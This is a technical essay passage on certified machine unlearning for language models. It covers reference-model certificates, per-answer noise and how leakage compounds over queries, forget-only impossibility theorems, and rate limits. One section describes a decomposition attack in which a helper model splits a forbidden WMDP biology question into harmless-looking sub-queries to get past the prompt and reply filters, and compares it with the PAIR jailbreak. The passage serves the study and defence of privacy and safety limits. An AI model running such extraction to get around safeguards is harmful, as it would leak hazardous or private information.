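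A guarantee of closeness to the reference model also prevents the unlearned model from being much safer than the reference. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' test with 128 samples, the model unlearned with RULE leaked 4.1% of the TOFU answers, while the retrained reference leaked 62.2%. If those rates held on average over training runs, a certificate against plain retraining would need a κ of at least 2.7. A developer who wants a model to reveal less than the reference does has to give up closeness to it.

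*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) takes this as a reason to abandon the comparison. It asks whether to prefer a model that never trained on a person's data but may still reveal private facts about them, or one that did train on the data but is certified not to reveal those facts. This is a good question, since a model that never saw the data can infer a fact from other documents. However, the paper goes too far in claiming that even certified indistinguishability gives no guarantee about outputs. The certificate compares the probabilities of outcomes, including outputs, so it does give a guarantee relative to the reference model, even though two models with similar weights can behave very differently.

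### Fresh noise in every answer

A provider that keeps the weights private could protect the replies instead. It would pass each reply through a mechanism that adds fresh randomness, so that for any prompt, no reply is more than e^κ times as likely as it would be if the reference model used the same mechanism.

This protection weakens with each query. The probability of a whole conversation is a product with one factor per reply, each conditional on the replies before it. Each factor can be up to e^κ times as large as under the reference model, so after N queries the attacker may succeed up to e^(Nκ) times as often as against the reference. The argument also covers attackers who adapt their prompts.

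Suppose κ = 0.01, and the same attack on the reference succeeds once in a million times. A 50% chance of success requires

e^(0.01N) × 10⁻⁶ ≥ 0.5, or N ≥ ln(500,000)/0.01 = 1,312.2,

which means at least 1,313 queries.

| Queries | Highest success rate, κ = 0.01 for the weights | Highest success rate, κ = 0.01 for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 in a million | 2.7 in a million |
| 500 | 1.01 in a million | 148 in a million |
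| 1,000 | 1.01 in a million | 2.2% |
| 1,313 | 1.01 in a million | 50.4% |

The table assumes that the attacker's success rate against the reference stays at one in a million, no matter how many queries the attacker sends. Both limits rise if extra queries also help against the reference, for example by letting the attacker test guesses.

The minimum of 1,313 is valid but very loose, because it assumes that every reply favours the truth by the full factor. No mechanism within the limit can do this, since some of its replies must count against the truth. The most revealing mechanism the limit allows answers "yes" or "no", with "yes" 50.25% of the time for the unlearned model and 49.75% for the reference. The gap between the two expected counts of "yes" grows in proportion to N, while chance fluctuations grow with its square root. An attacker who counts the replies needs about 226,000 of them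 to reach 50%.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) uses this square-root growth to protect a group of models by adding noise to their predictions. Its formula allows 2,261 answers at κ = 0.001 each before the total reaches 0.5, compared with 500 under simple multiplication, but there is a small probability δ, here one in a million, that the limit fails.

Other guarantees on answers hold only on average across prompts. In *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026), a verifier checks each draft reply, and the model revises it until the verifier accepts or the attempts run out. Statistical calibration sets the number of attempts so that, averaged over prompts, replies rarely reveal deleted information. If 1% of prompts still leak, an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly.

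### Approximate certificates, large forget sets and pooled accounts

Most practical certificates include such a δ, and the limit on success becomes

P(success against W) ≤ e^κ · P(success against W₀) + δ.

Koloskova and colleagues use κ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ in their experiments. With these values, the limit for the deleted number is about one in 100,000 instead of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. A method could leave the number fully readable in one out of 100,000 runs and still satisfy the certificate. That may be acceptable for a single customer, but much less so for a company that handles millions of deletions.

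When the guarantee applies to each answer, the δ terms add up across queries. A mechanism that prints the number once in 100,000 replies and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference satisfies κ = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁵. After 69,315 queries, an attacker has a 50% chance of having seen the number.

A guarantee that covers single records weakens as the forget set grows. As Koloskova and colleagues explain, differential privacy at levels κ and δ for one record gives only kκ and k · e^(kκ) · δ for k records. If the card number appears in 100 order records, κ is 0.01 and δ is 10⁻⁵, then the combined κ is 1 and the combined δ is about 0.003. With 1,000 records, the factor e^(kκ) is about 22,000 and the combined δ exceeds 1, so the guarantee no longer limits anything. A method designed for unlearning can instead provide a certificate that covers the whole forget set, but it must then add enough noise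 to hide the whole set.

Pooling accounts can affect a guarantee on answers, but not a certificate for the weights, which holds for all accounts at once. If a provider allows 100 queries per account, 14 accounts together exceed the minimum of 1,313. N therefore has to count every query whose answer reaches the same attacker, but a provider may be unable to tell which accounts belong together.

### Can a language model earn a certificate?

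Retraining without the forget set gives κ = 0. To reduce the compute this takes, a developer can split the data into shards, train one model on each and combine their answers. A deletion then requires retraining only the model whose shard contained the record. *SoK* (2026) describes the trade-off that more shards reduce the compute for each deletion but leave less data per model and more models to maintain. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) proposes exact deletion for language models with billions of parameters, so size alone does not rule out a certificate. A developer must plan for either approach before training, so neither helps with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

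For ordinary models, Koloskova and colleagues shrink the weights to a fixed maximum length and then fine-tune on the retained data, adding Gaussian noise to every update. They limit the size of each gradient, so they need no assumptions about the shape of the loss. Their two main test networks had about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters. After deleting 10% of CIFAR-10, they needed 23 epochs to reach 50% accuracy with this method and 30 with retraining. In one run, accuracy fell almost to zero during the noisy updates and then recovered.

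The standard deviation of the required noise is proportional to 1/κ, so lowering κ from 1 to the 0.01 used above makes it 100 times as large. The noise also does more damage to larger models, because the total length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. At the same standard deviation per weight, the vector would be about 630 times as long in an 8-billion-parameter model as in the 20,000-parameter network. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied the method to a small image transformer. Its accuracy dropped from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 further steps.

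They also explain why a certificate that holds for every possible starting model can save little time over retraining from scratch. If a short noisy run could turn any starting model into nearly the same good model, it would also work from random weights, and so would be a faster way to train. They instead add noise to one block of weights at a time and replace the worst-case starting distance with the likely distance between the original and retrained models. This prevented the collapse in their image experiments. But they had to estimate that distance, so the certificate is only as reliable as the estimate.

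A developer can also add less noise by using the retained data to decide how much is necessary. Heinzler and colleagues illustrate this with a median. Differential privacy requires enough noise to cover data in which a few records could move the median across the whole range. Unlearning only has to hide the deleted records, and if the retained values lie close together around the median, no deletion can have moved it far. The researchers prove similar savings for several standard statistical problems but don't address how much computation it takes to find the right amount of noise.

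Most unlearning methods for language models use little or none of the retained data. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) study methods that use only gradients from the forget set. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four data sets, changing only when each model saw the set that would later be removed. Retraining without that set would give every version of a given model the same reference model. Yet the same unlearning procedure produced different results across versions, and in 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was weakest when the forget set had come last. Their theorem for linear regression shows that gradient ascent drives two models trained in different orders apart exponentially, so they cannot both stay close to one reference. The theorem assumes a shared reference, which may not exist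 if the order of the retained data sets also differs.

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove a more general limit on unlearning algorithms that receive only the trained model and the records to forget. In the simplest case, the model stores only the leftmost positive example on a line. Retraining without that example would move the model to the next positive example, whose position the model never stored.

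Suppose 1,000 data sets share the leftmost example and differ in the next. The algorithm receives the same input in all 1,000 cases, so its output distribution must also be the same. For a certificate at level κ, this distribution must give each of the 1,000 correct results a probability of nearly e^(−κ). These probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, so κ must be at least about ln 1,000, or 6.9.

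To avoid this, the model has to memorise more. Let M be the trained model and S the training data. For n records from N possible positions and deletions of up to m records, where m is at most n/2, the theorem requires

I(M;S) ≥ m · [log₂(N/n) − β log₂(N/n − 1) − h(β)],

where β limits the probability that unlearning produces the wrong model. With 1,000 records, 1,024,000 positions, deletions of up to 100 records and β = 0.01, the model must hold about 980 bits about its data. Ordinary training keeps only 10 bits. In another of their examples, a regression on 8,000 records outputs zero for every coefficient and so contains no information about the data, but near-exact unlearning of single records requires at least 1,585 bits.

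Removing one customer's data from a model without using the other customers' records requires the model to store a good deal of information about those other customers. This creates a privacy risk, because anyone who has the weights has access to that information.

The theorem covers only algorithms that must handle every data set and every request, and it does not apply to a developer who keeps the training data, so it does not prove that certified unlearning is impossible for language models. Radić and colleagues have not applied their bounds to modern architectures. Language models already memorise a lot, but nobody knows whether they memorise the information that unlearning requires or whether an unlearning algorithm could use it. A more practical obstacle is that a certificate needs a list of records to remove. According to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), requests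 to remove facts or capabilities need not correspond to any identifiable part of the training data. Without such a list, there is no agreed reference to measure against.

### Information censorship

A provider can also limit leakage without any reference model. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, consider an attacker who never asks the forbidden question. A second language model splits the question into harmless-looking parts, sends them to the target model and combines the answers. They score the attack by how much it raises the attacker's belief in the correct answer, from p₀ to p₁:

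leakage = p₁ · log(p₁/p₀).

A test on biology questions from WMDP used 2024 models with filters on both prompts and replies. Splitting the question gave an average leakage of 0.95 with one attacking model and 0.59 with another. The jailbreak method PAIR gave 0.43 and 0.28 and triggered the filters more often. None of the individual replies had to be harmful, so judging replies one at a time would miss much of this leakage.

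Information censorship is a limit on the expected leakage under the worst prompts and the worst prior beliefs in a specified collection. Unlike a limit on mutual information, it counts only forbidden answers, so an attacker may become as certain as they like of a harmless conclusion.

If each interaction leaks at most ℓ, then k interactions chosen in advance leak at most kℓ plus a term for the dependence between replies. Glukhov and colleagues note that this term vanishes if the replies are independent given the attacker's beliefs, but a language model's replies are not guaranteed to be. For the model that returns an encryption key to one prompt and an encrypted record to another, this term accounts for all of the leakage.

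Their mechanism returns the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns a safe string, such as an empty reply. The provider sets t to the limit ℓ divided by the largest leakage that any prompt could cause, capped at 1. If the worst answer leaks 1 bit and the limit is 0.01 bits, the model answers 1% of the time, and its usefulness also falls to 1% on every prompt where the provider applies the mechanism.

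An attacker who sends the same prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of getting the answer. The expected leakage is 0.63 bits, which is within the limit of 1 bit for 100 interactions. The mechanism limits average leakage by making full answers rare, so it resembles a certificate with a large δ. To set t, the provider must also know the worst leakage over all prompts and beliefs, which nobody can calculate for a language model.

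Glukhov and colleagues prove that some loss of usefulness is unavoidable under any such mechanism. If an honest user wants to know nearly the same thing as the attacker, the limit on what the attacker can learn also limits what the user can learn. The loss is smaller when the user's question has little to do with the forbidden one.

### Rate limits and hidden outputs

Under the Fano limit, a cap on queries guarantees something only if there is also a proven ceiling on how much each reply can reveal. A rate limit is weaker still, because it doesn't cap the total number of queries. At 60 requests a minute, an attacker can send 1,313 queries in 22 minutes and 226,000 in less than three days.

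Withholding token probabilities cannot increase leakage, because the sampled text depends on the target only through those probabilities. The attacker can still estimate them by sampling. Measuring a probability of 1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 samples, which is a large but feasible number. A probability of 10⁻¹² is too small to estimate this way, so hiding the probabilities protects answers that the model would almost never print, but not those it prints readily.

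Hidden reasoning works the same way. The final reply may reveal less than the reasoning behind it, but it can still contain the entire secret. Kaneko and Baldwin's results suggest that revealing less and sampling at a lower temperature can increase the effort an attack requires, but they do not establish a minimum effort.

A developer can check an API's documentation for which of these outputs a model returns and how many requests an account may send. These are terms of service, which the provider can change for the next model or for a customer on a different plan. A claim about a minimum number of queries should therefore specify the interface it assumes, including whether the provider offers fine-tuning. An attacker who can fine-tune the model may be able to get in one reply what would have taken thousands of replies through the original interface.
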